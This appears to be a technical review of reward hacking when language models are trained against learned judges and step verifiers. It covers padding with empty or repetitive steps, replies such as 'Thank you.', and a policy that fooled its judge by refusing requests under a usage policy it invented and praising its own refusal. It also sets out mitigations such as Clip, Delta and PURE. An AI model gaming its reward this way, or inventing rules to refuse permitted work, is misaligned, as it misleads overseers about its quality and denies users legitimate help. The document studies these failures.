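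Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the 2022 experiment with current methods in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller judges on its scores, and trained policies against those judges with GRPO on general instructions. With judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually received the maximum of 9 from the training judge while the gold score fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but every run ended in severe exploitation. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the exploitation.

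The same study showed that a policy can fool the gold judge too. Some judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring, and the policies trained against them earned high gold scores. One of those policies did so by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and adding a note praising the refusal. A rising gold score is therefore reassuring only if the policy can't fool the gold model. In mathematics, the answer check can replace the gold model and is much harder to fool.

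There is less evidence from reasoning tasks, but it is consistent with these findings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a language model as judge. In one run, the true reward collapsed even though the judge could see the correct answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that step verifiers have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning than in choosing among answers, and that their noisier scores may lead to severe exploitation. None of these experiments fitted the 2022 curve to step-level rewards, so anyone training on a step verifier has to measure where the peak is.

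### Why many recipes drop the KL term

Despite the risk, many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Their examples include the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, which were trained with rule-based rewards. When the reward is an answer check, the policy has few grader errors to exploit, so keeping it near its starting point mainly limits what it can learn. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the reference model.

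That argument is much weaker for a step verifier, whose scores become less reliable as the policy's writing changes. Copying a recipe designed for the answer check removes the penalty, one of the few safeguards against exploitation. Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee protection, however, and Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out of their default runs, even though these included learned judges, because it hadn't improved performance.

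Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising sharp changes instead of distance. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \mu\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde r$ is the learned reward, $J$ is its expected value under the policy and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that many exploits sit on narrow peaks, where a trivial change in formatting earns a much higher score. If true quality varies smoothly between similar answers, such a jump must be an error in the scoring. In the GSM8K run, the gradient norm rose as the exploitation set in, and regularising it prevented the collapse. Across their experiments the method did better than a KL penalty.

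They also studied reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy. The policy can then keep moving, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves in each stage. In their tests, resets led the policy to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The theory also covers only sharp errors in the reward. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every harmless filler sentence has a wide, flat error when used as a training reward, and the theory gives no reason to expect gradient regularisation to protect against it.

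### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and gives the policy the average score, or a more cautious figure such as the average minus the standard deviation. If one model scores a bad answer too highly, lower scores from the others reduce the reward.

How much this helps depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Write the error of member $i$ on an answer as $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all members and the $e_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ members has the error

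$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i, \qquad \text{whose random part has variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Using five members cuts the typical size of the random part by a little over half but does not change $b$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, its true reward approaches what the members' average score would produce, including the effect of any bias in that average.

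Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. But once a policy had been trained against one of them, their scores for its answers differed more, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

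Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. When the largest reward models chose among sampled summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, explicit exploitation of the reward was most common with single models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles.

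But some exploits earned high scores from every member of the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. When they trained models to write high-quality summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, and they left out numbers. The members' scores differed usefully on borderline cases, but far from the training data they were all wrong in the same direction.

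Step verifiers in an ensemble probably also share errors, particularly if they start from the same base model and learn from the same model's completions. Training them on different kinds of labels, such as sampled completions for one and a judge's verdicts for another, might make their errors less correlated than changing the seed would. Either way, every verifier in the ensemble has to score every step.

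### Instability that comes from the optimiser

A run can also fail when its reward is sound. The faults below can all occur with a reward that checks only the final answer, and they are easy to mistake for exploitation on a training curve.

The most familiar problem is entropy collapse. The policy samples likely tokens more often, so the likely tokens that lead to reward receive most of the reinforcement and become even more likely, until the policy's answers lose their variety. An answer check then gives every answer in a group the same reward, and the advantages fall to zero. A step verifier's scores are seldom exactly equal, however, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so a group with scores between 0.900 and 0.902 can produce updates as large as one with scores between 0 and 1. The policy then learns from noise in the verifier. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant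 that omits this division.

Two usual remedies for entropy collapse are adding a small entropy bonus and loosening the upper clipping limit in PPO or GRPO. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a rewarded token with a probability of 1% stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The limit thus holds back the unlikely tokens that would add variety. DAPO raises only the upper limit for this reason, and Liu, Yu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 for the upper limit and 0.2 for the lower when they trained their reasoning judges.

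Per-token clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further, but it doesn't strictly limit the movement, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can still shift that probability. Trainers therefore also clip the whole gradient to prevent oversized updates. If its norm $\lVert g\rVert$ exceeds a threshold $c$, they multiply the gradient by $c/\lVert g\rVert$, which limits the effect of any one extreme batch. Lower learning rates and fewer updates per batch also help.

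All these limits restrict how far the model moves from the latest policy, not from the original one. They slow the model down, but many small steps can still lead it to exploit the verifier's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

PPO has a further weak point in its value model. Shen and colleagues set out the usual way of turning its predictions into advantages:

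$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda_{\text{G}})^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $V$ is the value model's prediction, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda_{\text{G}}$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda_{\text{G}} = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, if the value model's prediction for the next prefix is 0.3 too high, the current token gets 0.3 too much credit. At $\lambda_{\text{G}} = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Common remedies are to set $\lambda_{\text{G}}$ close to 1, to train the value model for a while before updating the policy, or to do without a value model, as GRPO does.

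The last fault lies in the software. For speed, most systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Differences in numerical precision and in the order of operations mean that the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. The update then treats the answers as samples from a policy that didn't quite produce them. The discrepancy can build up over long answers: a difference of 0.01% per token, always in the same direction, becomes a factor of 2.7 after 10,000 tokens. Engineers reduce it by matching the precision of the two programs, and correct for the rest by weighting each token by

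$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},\; C\right)$$

where the cap $C$ keeps rare large ratios from destabilising the update.

Repeating the run with the same settings, but with the answer check as the only reward, can help separate these faults from exploitation. If that run also collapses, the optimiser is the first thing to check. If only the run with the step verifier fails, the verifier's scores are the more likely cause, and tighter limits on how far the model moves will probably only delay the failure.

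## A model that fills its answers with easy steps, and two ways to bound the reward

In 2024 Jiaxuan Gao (not the Gao who led OpenAI's study of overoptimisation) and colleagues ran a comparison that the earlier papers had left out. They trained a model with only the answer check as the reward, then trained the same starting model with a step verifier's scores added. The second run left the model worse than it was before training, because it learned to pad its answers with steps that earned reward but didn't help solve the problem. Several later papers report the same failure.

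### From working to filler

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train the policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH. The verifier started from the same model and followed the *Math-Shepherd* recipe, with hard labels from eight completions per step. A larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote 16 solutions to each training question and the completions used to label their steps. Gao and colleagues kept only the questions whose 16 solutions included both right and wrong answers.

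As training went on, the answers grew much longer and the number of steps rose sharply, which did not happen in the runs without step scores. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained policy wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve" as separate steps, none of which contained any mathematics. The verifier scored these between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later in the answer, the steps were only an emoji (0.20) and the single words "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The return for the whole answer was 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps because no step can score above 1 and a correct answer adds only 5.

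The verifier scored these steps roughly correctly. Under these labels, a step is correct if a competent model can still finish the problem from there, and "Understand pattern" doesn't prevent that. The one-word steps rightly got low scores, but they still earned the model reward.

### Why another step always pays

Apart from the KL penalty, the reward for an answer in this experiment is the sum of its step scores $r_k$ plus $5\cdot\text{Correct}$ from the answer check. Every step score is above zero, so the policy always earns more by continuing than by stopping. Six filler steps at 0.9 earn 5.4, more than the 5 for a correct answer. At 0.12, the score for "ready", it takes 42 steps to earn more than 5.

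A better verifier would not necessarily help. Even if it ranked every step perfectly, with all the filler at the bottom, padding would still raise the total reward as long as the lowest score was above zero.

The KL penalty did not prevent the padding either. Repetitive text probably adds little to the penalty, because after forty lines of "Step done." the reference model also assigns a high probability to another one.

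### Penalties, averages and centred scores

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that in training from human feedback, where a reward model gives one score to a whole response, much of the gain in reward came from longer responses. Trainers already had two common countermeasures, a length penalty and length normalisation. Gao and colleagues adapted the length penalty by subtracting a fixed amount for each step. Length normalisation divides the sum of the step scores by the number of steps to give an average.

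They tested both on made-up answers before trying anything in training. They took a correct solution to a word problem about sharing out 220 baseball cards and padded it in three ways: with nonsense steps at the end, with copies of a middle step, and with copies of the last sentence, "The answer is: 110". They then compared each padded version's return with the original's. The length penalty still gave a higher return to solutions padded with nonsense steps or copies of the middle step, and both methods gave a higher return to solutions with enough copies of the last sentence.

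For example, suppose a correct answer has four steps, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. One padded version repeats the last step six more times, at 0.95 each, and another adds six nonsense steps at 0.3 each. The answer check adds 5 to the reward for all three.

| Rule for the step scores | Original | Last line repeated | Nonsense added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.45 | 9.15 | 5.25 |
| Sum, minus 0.2 per step | 2.65 | 7.15 | 3.25 |
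| Average | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

A penalty stops padding only if it is larger than the filler's score. Here it would have to exceed 0.95 to stop the repeated last line, and at that level nearly every genuine step loses reward too, so the policy does best by writing as few steps as possible. (The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the penalty by the step's position. This would eventually make padding unprofitable, but it would also charge the late steps of a long, honest solution the most.)

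A new step raises the average whenever it scores above the average of the earlier steps. A nonsensical step usually doesn't, but a step that states the correct answer often does, because a verifier trained on completions gives its highest scores once the answer has been stated.

Training runs have since confirmed this. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added averaged step scores to the answer check and trained three models with GRPO. Entropy fell quickly towards zero, while the answers kept getting longer and filled with wordy, repetitive steps. All three models had lower average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks than with the answer check alone: 35.3% against 37.2%, 47.3% against 49.9%, and 15.7% against 23.6%. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies exploited the reward by changing the number of steps. When the step average made up 40% of the reward, they split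 simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another rule that divided by the step count, they put the whole solution into a single step, which then scored one out of one.

*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loophole involving code comments. The verifier scored each line of a program, so the policy could collect reward by writing extra lines. Dividing the reward by the number of lines limited this, but the policy could still get good scores from comments, which are much easier to write than working code. Dai and colleagues therefore labelled comments as 0 in the verifier's training data. Their labels ran from −1 for a bad line to +1 for a good one, so 0 was neutral. A verifier whose scores run from 0 to 1 has no such neutral value.

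Centring the scores, as the step-level rule in *DeepSeekMath* does, creates one afterwards, but empty openings that score 0.98 will probably still be above average and so earn reward. When Gao and colleagues tried this normalisation, it looked nearly harmless after two epochs, with greedy accuracy on MATH (where the model always chooses the most likely next token) at 29.66%. Accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch on and ended at 12.36% after the fifth.

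### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to put a ceiling on what the step scores can earn. The first, Clip, picks a threshold $\eta$ and replaces each score with

$$r^{\text{clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

This acts as a length penalty of $\eta$ per step, with any positive result then set to zero. Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it reduce the total, so the total can never exceed zero. With $\eta = 0.85$ (a value chosen for this example), the four scores above become 0, −0.15, 0 and 0. Repeating the last line adds nothing, and each of the six nonsense lines lowers the total by 0.55.

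Clip gives every good step a reward of zero, whether it is passable or excellent. It also sums the penalties, so a long solution with several doubtful steps is penalised more than a short one with a single doubtful step. Clip also requires choosing a threshold. If it is too low, the verifier has almost no influence, and if it is too high, nearly every step is penalised and the policy has a reason to write fewer steps.

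The second method, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r^{\Delta}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because the answer check already judges it. For any earlier step, the return is the sum of the rewards from that step on, and nearly everything cancels:

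$$\begin{aligned} G_k &= (r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} + 5\cdot\text{Correct}\\ &= r_k + 5\cdot\text{Correct}\end{aligned}$$

Each step is therefore credited with its own score plus the answer check, however many steps follow. The cancellation is exact only without discounting. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses potential-based shaping, which subtracts in the opposite order and so rewards the rise in score from one step to the next.

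The table gives the return from each step of the four-step answer, including the reward of 5 for being correct. The last column applies Clip, then Delta.

| Step | Score | Raw sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 8.45 | 4.85 | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 7.55 | 4.85 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 6.85 | 5.00 | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

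Only the second step is doubtful. The raw returns mostly reflect how many steps are left. Clip marks down both the first and second steps, while Delta marks down only the second.

Delta discards a step's effect on later scores. If the first step had led to the weak second one, it would still keep its own high score, and only the answer check could penalise it. Discarding this effect may matter little with this kind of verifier, because a score learned from completions is already a forecast of how the rest will go. It would matter more with a verifier trained to judge only whether each step is valid.

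Over a whole answer, Delta's rewards add up to $r_1 + 5\cdot\text{Correct}$, which includes no step score except the first. The later scores affect training only because PPO credits each step with the return from that point on. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless, but here the reward for step $k-1$ contains the score of step $k$, so Delta grades each step separately more than it maximises any total.

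The tests with made-up answers compared whole-answer returns, which under Delta stay the same by construction when the padding comes after the first step. Step by step, though, Delta still slightly favours adding more lines. In the example, stopping after the last line leaves a return of 5. If the policy instead writes a nonsense line that scores 0.3, followed by at least one more line, the nonsense line's return is 5.3. This bonus is always below 1 and, unlike the raw sum, doesn't build up with length. Applying Clip first removes the bonus by lowering that line's return to 4.45. Delta in turn stops Clip's losses from accumulating over a long solution.

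*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) later bounded the return differently, by taking the lowest step score instead of their sum.

### A small gain over the answer check

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs with each reward. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 1. The figures are for the final model unless marked with an earlier epoch.

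| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer check | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer check + outcome verifier | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Answer check + raw step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Answer check + normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Answer check + normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Answer check + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
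| Answer check + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Answer check + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The outcome verifier did not improve results. Using the raw step scores as the reward cut greedy accuracy by more than half within one epoch, and performance fell further after that. Clip and Delta each prevented this collapse with the same step-level verifier.

The gain over the answer check alone is much less impressive. Both methods together added 0.86 points of greedy accuracy, or about 43 of the 5,000 test questions. The standard error of a single score near 31% on a test of that size is about 0.65 points, so this gap could easily be luck. Clip alone did slightly worse than the answer check on greedy accuracy, and Delta alone was only 0.1 points ahead. Routine training choices had effects of a similar size. When Gao and colleagues trained with only the answer check on batches of 8,192 answers,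 drawing eight answers to each of 1,024 questions gave 0.46 points more than drawing one answer to each of 8,192 questions.

They repeated the comparison on five more Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, including some specialised in mathematics. The gains from adding Clip and Delta to the answer check on MATH, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Greedy | Sampled | At least one right in 16 |
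|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.86 | +1.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | +0.68 | +1.84 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +0.44 | +0.41 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.40 | +1.78 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | −0.42 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.22 | +1.27 | +0.14 |

Sampled accuracy rose for all six models, by about 1.2 points on average, and that consistency is better evidence of a real effect than any single model's result. Greedy accuracy rose by less than half a point on average and fell for one model. The paper's largest improvements are over the untrained models, and most of that improvement comes from the answer check. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, gained 28.46 points in sampled accuracy, but 27.19 of them came without any step scores, largely because the original model tended to produce stray characters when sampled.

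Line-level rewards brought a similar gain in code generation. Dai and colleagues compared them with unit tests alone, which serve as the answer check. With the safeguards, the rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark from 27.5% to 28.5%. Using the verifier only to initialise PPO's value model, without line-level rewards, raised it to 29.6%.

In the last column of the Qwen table, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts hardly changed. This suggests that in mathematics the step scores made the policy somewhat more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes, but helped it solve few new ones. Step scores are supposed to help most on questions where every attempt fails, but there is little sign of that here.

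## Summing step scores or taking the lowest: the PURE experiments

Clip and Delta still sum the step scores but limit how large the total reward can get. Cheng and colleagues argue in *Stop Summation* that summing itself leads policies to exploit step verifiers. Their method, PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning), uses the lowest step score instead. Their 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed after about 25 updates when trained on summed scores. The same policy, trained on the lowest score from the same verifier, ran for more than 200 updates before the exploitation began, even without any check of the final answers.

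### Rewarding the plan and punishing the attempt

The verifier in these experiments gives wrong steps negative scores, so it lacks the flaw that let a policy in Gao and colleagues' runs earn reward for a single emoji. But summing its scores still misleads the policy, as Cheng and colleagues show with a nine-step answer from training. The first three steps were thinking about the problem and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six were an attempted solution and scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32.

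The thinking steps therefore had summed returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns. Even the first solution step, which scored 0.90, had a return of −0.17 because of the mistakes after it. Leaving aside the baseline, the update makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. Stopping after the three thinking steps would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. General remarks about a problem are less likely to get a negative score than calculations, because they are hard to get wrong.

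### The minimum-form return

PURE replaces the sum with a rule based on the worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score $r_w$, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers transform the scores first and then add them up as usual:

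$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax that gives lower scores more weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step keeps its full score, the others drop to zero, and the ordinary sum becomes the minimum-form return.

The table works through an invented answer with one bad step. The baseline and the KL penalty are left out.

| Step | Score | Summed return | Minimum-form return | Return after the transform, $T=1$ |
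|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.10 |
| 2. More planning | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.01 |
| 3. Correct calculation | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.11 |
| 4. Arithmetic mistake | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.21 |
| 5. Conclusion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.10 |

When the step scores are summed, even the mistake has a positive return, because a step with a good score follows it. Taking the minimum prevents padding from increasing the return, since an extra score can never raise the lowest one.

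This protection depends on the temperature. At $T=0.1$, which the main experiments used, the returns match the minimum column to two decimal places. At $T=1$ the total is only a weighted average, and twenty more planning steps scored 0.9 would raise it from 0.10 to 0.65. A short comparison on Qwen2.5-7B reports an average accuracy of 45.6% at $T=0.1$ and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1, but the five benchmark scores behind the 45.6% are identical to those of a different run in the same paper, so one set is probably a copying error.

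In a blog post published before the paper, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that people who use step verifiers to choose among answers usually rank them by the lowest step score or by the product of the scores. The team rejected the product because it can't handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long answers. The minimum also suits this verifier, whose training labels record whether each step is valid.

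Li, Wang and colleagues object in *Step-GRPO* that the minimum can put too much weight on detours. If a policy makes a mistake and then corrects it, the mistake still sets the return for every step before it, and the correction earns nothing. Their method reduces each answer to a single score, so it doesn't test PURE's step-by-step returns. The objection matters most for policies that write long, self-correcting solutions.

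### Three rewards and three base models

Cheng and colleagues built their verifier by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human step labels in PRM800K. It averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the best earlier verifier in their comparison, so an unusually weak verifier is unlikely to explain any failures in training the reasoning model.

The policies started from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They practised on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight answers per problem and a light KL penalty of weight 0.001. Each policy trained with three different rewards:

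- the verifier's scores only;
- the answer check only, worth 1 for a correct answer;
- a mix, with the verifier's scores on every problem and the answer check on a random tenth of them, about 800.

The verifier-only runs used half the learning rate of the others, which may have delayed their failures somewhat.

### How the runs developed

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the scores caused training to collapse at about step 25, both with the verifier alone and with the mixed reward. By step 80, average accuracy over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training record, shows that by step 300 of a summed run, the total step reward was rising while the share of correct answers had fallen to zero.

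In the same logs, the summed run stayed stable when the team checked the answers to all 8,000 problems instead of 800. It reached 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum form with all the answers checked. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter mainly when checked answers are scarce. Gao and colleagues also checked every answer, with five times the weight, but their summed run still failed. This may be because their verifier gave even bad steps a positive reward.

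With the minimum form and the verifier as the only reward, the model began exploiting the reward at about step 270. The share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their verifier-only experiments and call it inevitable. The mixed run on the same model stayed stable for its full 500 steps.

Both kinds of run with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, as training with the answer check alone, in about 30% as many updates. That figure doesn't include the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter verifier on every answer.

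### Plans without answers, giant steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits with different causes. One of them, thinking without solving, comes from the summed return. Asked to compute $1/\cos^2 10^\circ + 1/\sin^2 20^\circ + 1/\sin^2 40^\circ$, one policy wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use and how to combine the results. It never put in a number or reached the answer, which is 12.

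Answers made of one giant step came from a badly chosen baseline. PURE uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer with the others in its group. In one version, the researchers took the average reward per step in the other answers and subtracted it once for every step of the current answer. Suppose a group has two answers, both with a lowest score of 0.6, one with two steps and the other with six. Their average rewards per step are 0.3 and 0.1. At the first step, the advantages are

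$$\text{two steps: } 0.6 - 2\times 0.1 = 0.4, \qquad \text{six steps: } 0.6 - 6\times 0.3 = -1.2$$

The verifier rates the two answers equally, but the update favours the short one. Because the training code splits answers into steps at blank lines, the policy learned to stop writing blank lines, and *Logs of PURE* shows it settling at one very long step per answer. In one such answer, which the verifier could score only as a single step, the policy had to find the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It put a right angle in the wrong place and got $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30.

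The remedy was to average the other answers' returns over token positions and divide by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer, so the number of steps no longer affects the baseline. But the maximum is 8,192 tokens and most answers are far shorter, so the baseline is close to zero. Training will then nearly always make an answer more likely if all its steps score above zero, however little it contains.

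Empty or irrelevant replies were the most common exploit in the verifier-only runs, which eventually ended in them. The policy answered mathematics questions with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The verifier's input stops at the step being scored, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows. "Thank you." gets a high score because it would not be an error at the start of a longer answer.

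Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this exploit and may even encourage it, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. If 5% of genuine steps score badly, a ten-step solution has a 40% chance of containing at least one bad score, while a polite phrase has almost no chance of one. The answer check gives zero to replies that contain only a polite phrase, which is probably why checking even a tenth of the problems helped.

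Once the baseline no longer depended on the number of reasoning steps, the choice of advantage estimator mattered less. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed reward with RLOO, GRPO, PPO's value model and REINFORCE++, implemented without a group baseline. All four performed similarly for the first 150 training steps, but REINFORCE++ spiked at about step 220. The value model made learning slightly slower but steadier near the end, and added about 30% to the time for the forward and backward passes. The team kept RLOO as the best compromise.

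### A collapse within five updates

Another failure involved the answer check as well as the verifier. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed reward with the step rewards doubled. For the first 360 training steps, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no visible harm. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive answers passed the answer check for the first time. By step 365, reward and accuracy had fallen sharply.

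The answer check tests only the final result, so an answer that states the right number and then repeats itself until it hits the length limit can still pass. The verifier didn't penalise the repetition either, since its training data contained nothing like it. The length of these answers may have made the damage worse, since one that runs to the limit has about as many tokens as ten ordinary ones.

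The researchers conclude that these false positives caused the collapse, but their own test leaves room for doubt. They gave repetitive answers a reward of 0 even when the result was correct, and training still collapsed. They attribute this to the policy switching to near-synonyms, which their detector missed because it looks for identical stretches of text. The repetition may instead have been a symptom of a policy already breaking down for other reasons, such as an unstable optimiser, and the timing fits both explanations.

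### One benchmark behind the headline

In the best-known result of *Stop Summation*, the mixed run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 53.3% accuracy, five points above the run with the answer check alone. Much of that lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions. The table gives average percentage accuracy with and without AMC23.

| Base model and benchmarks | Untrained | Answer check | Verifier only | Mixed |
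|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all five | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without AMC23 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all five | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without AMC23 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all five | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without AMC23 | 31.9 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |

On the headline model, the mixed run solved 33 of the AMC23 questions and the other two runs solved 24 each. Without those nine extra questions, the average scores for the three rewards are within a point of one another. The 49.3 average reported for the verifier-only run is also wrong, because its five listed scores average 48.3, the same as for the answer check.

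The AMC23 score also varies erratically with the number of checked answers. *Logs of PURE* reports 65.0% with 80 checked answers, 82.5% with 800 and 72.5% with 8,000. The average of the other four benchmarks stayed between 44.1% and 46.0%, so there is no sign that 800 is a particularly good number.

The evidence for the mixed reward is stronger on the two less prominent models. Without AMC23, the mixed reward still beat the answer check by 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while using a tenth as many checked answers.

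All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so they chose from about ten for each Math model and twenty for Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the best one raises noisy scores, especially on small benchmarks, and hides the late failure of the verifier-only runs.

The choice of base models is another reason for caution. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites earlier evidence that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models do not. Gains over the untrained model are therefore weak evidence of a reward's quality, and comparing the results of different rewards is more informative.

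*Linking Process to Outcome*, by Zhang and colleagues, used PURE as a baseline with the same 7-billion-parameter Math model but different training problems. PURE scored 70.0% on AMC23 both with and without the answer check, below the original 82.5%. Over the same five benchmarks, PURE with the answer check averaged 51.4%, compared with 49.1% for the answer check alone and 48.0% for PURE with the verifier alone. The combination again scored highest, but by about half the original margin.

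### Whether a tenth of the answers is enough

The stability of the mixed run has been harder to reproduce than its accuracy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code with several random seeds and two new verifiers. Both verifiers started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and were trained on the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, while the other used no labels and learned from the probabilities the base model gave for the location of the first error in each solution when it read several together.

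When the label-trained verifier was the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 updates, even with the reward based on the lowest step score. The smaller Math model lasted several hundred updates. Adding correctness checks on a tenth of the answers did not reliably prevent exploitation. For both Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Math model, at least one run that combined this verifier with answer checks failed before the end of training.

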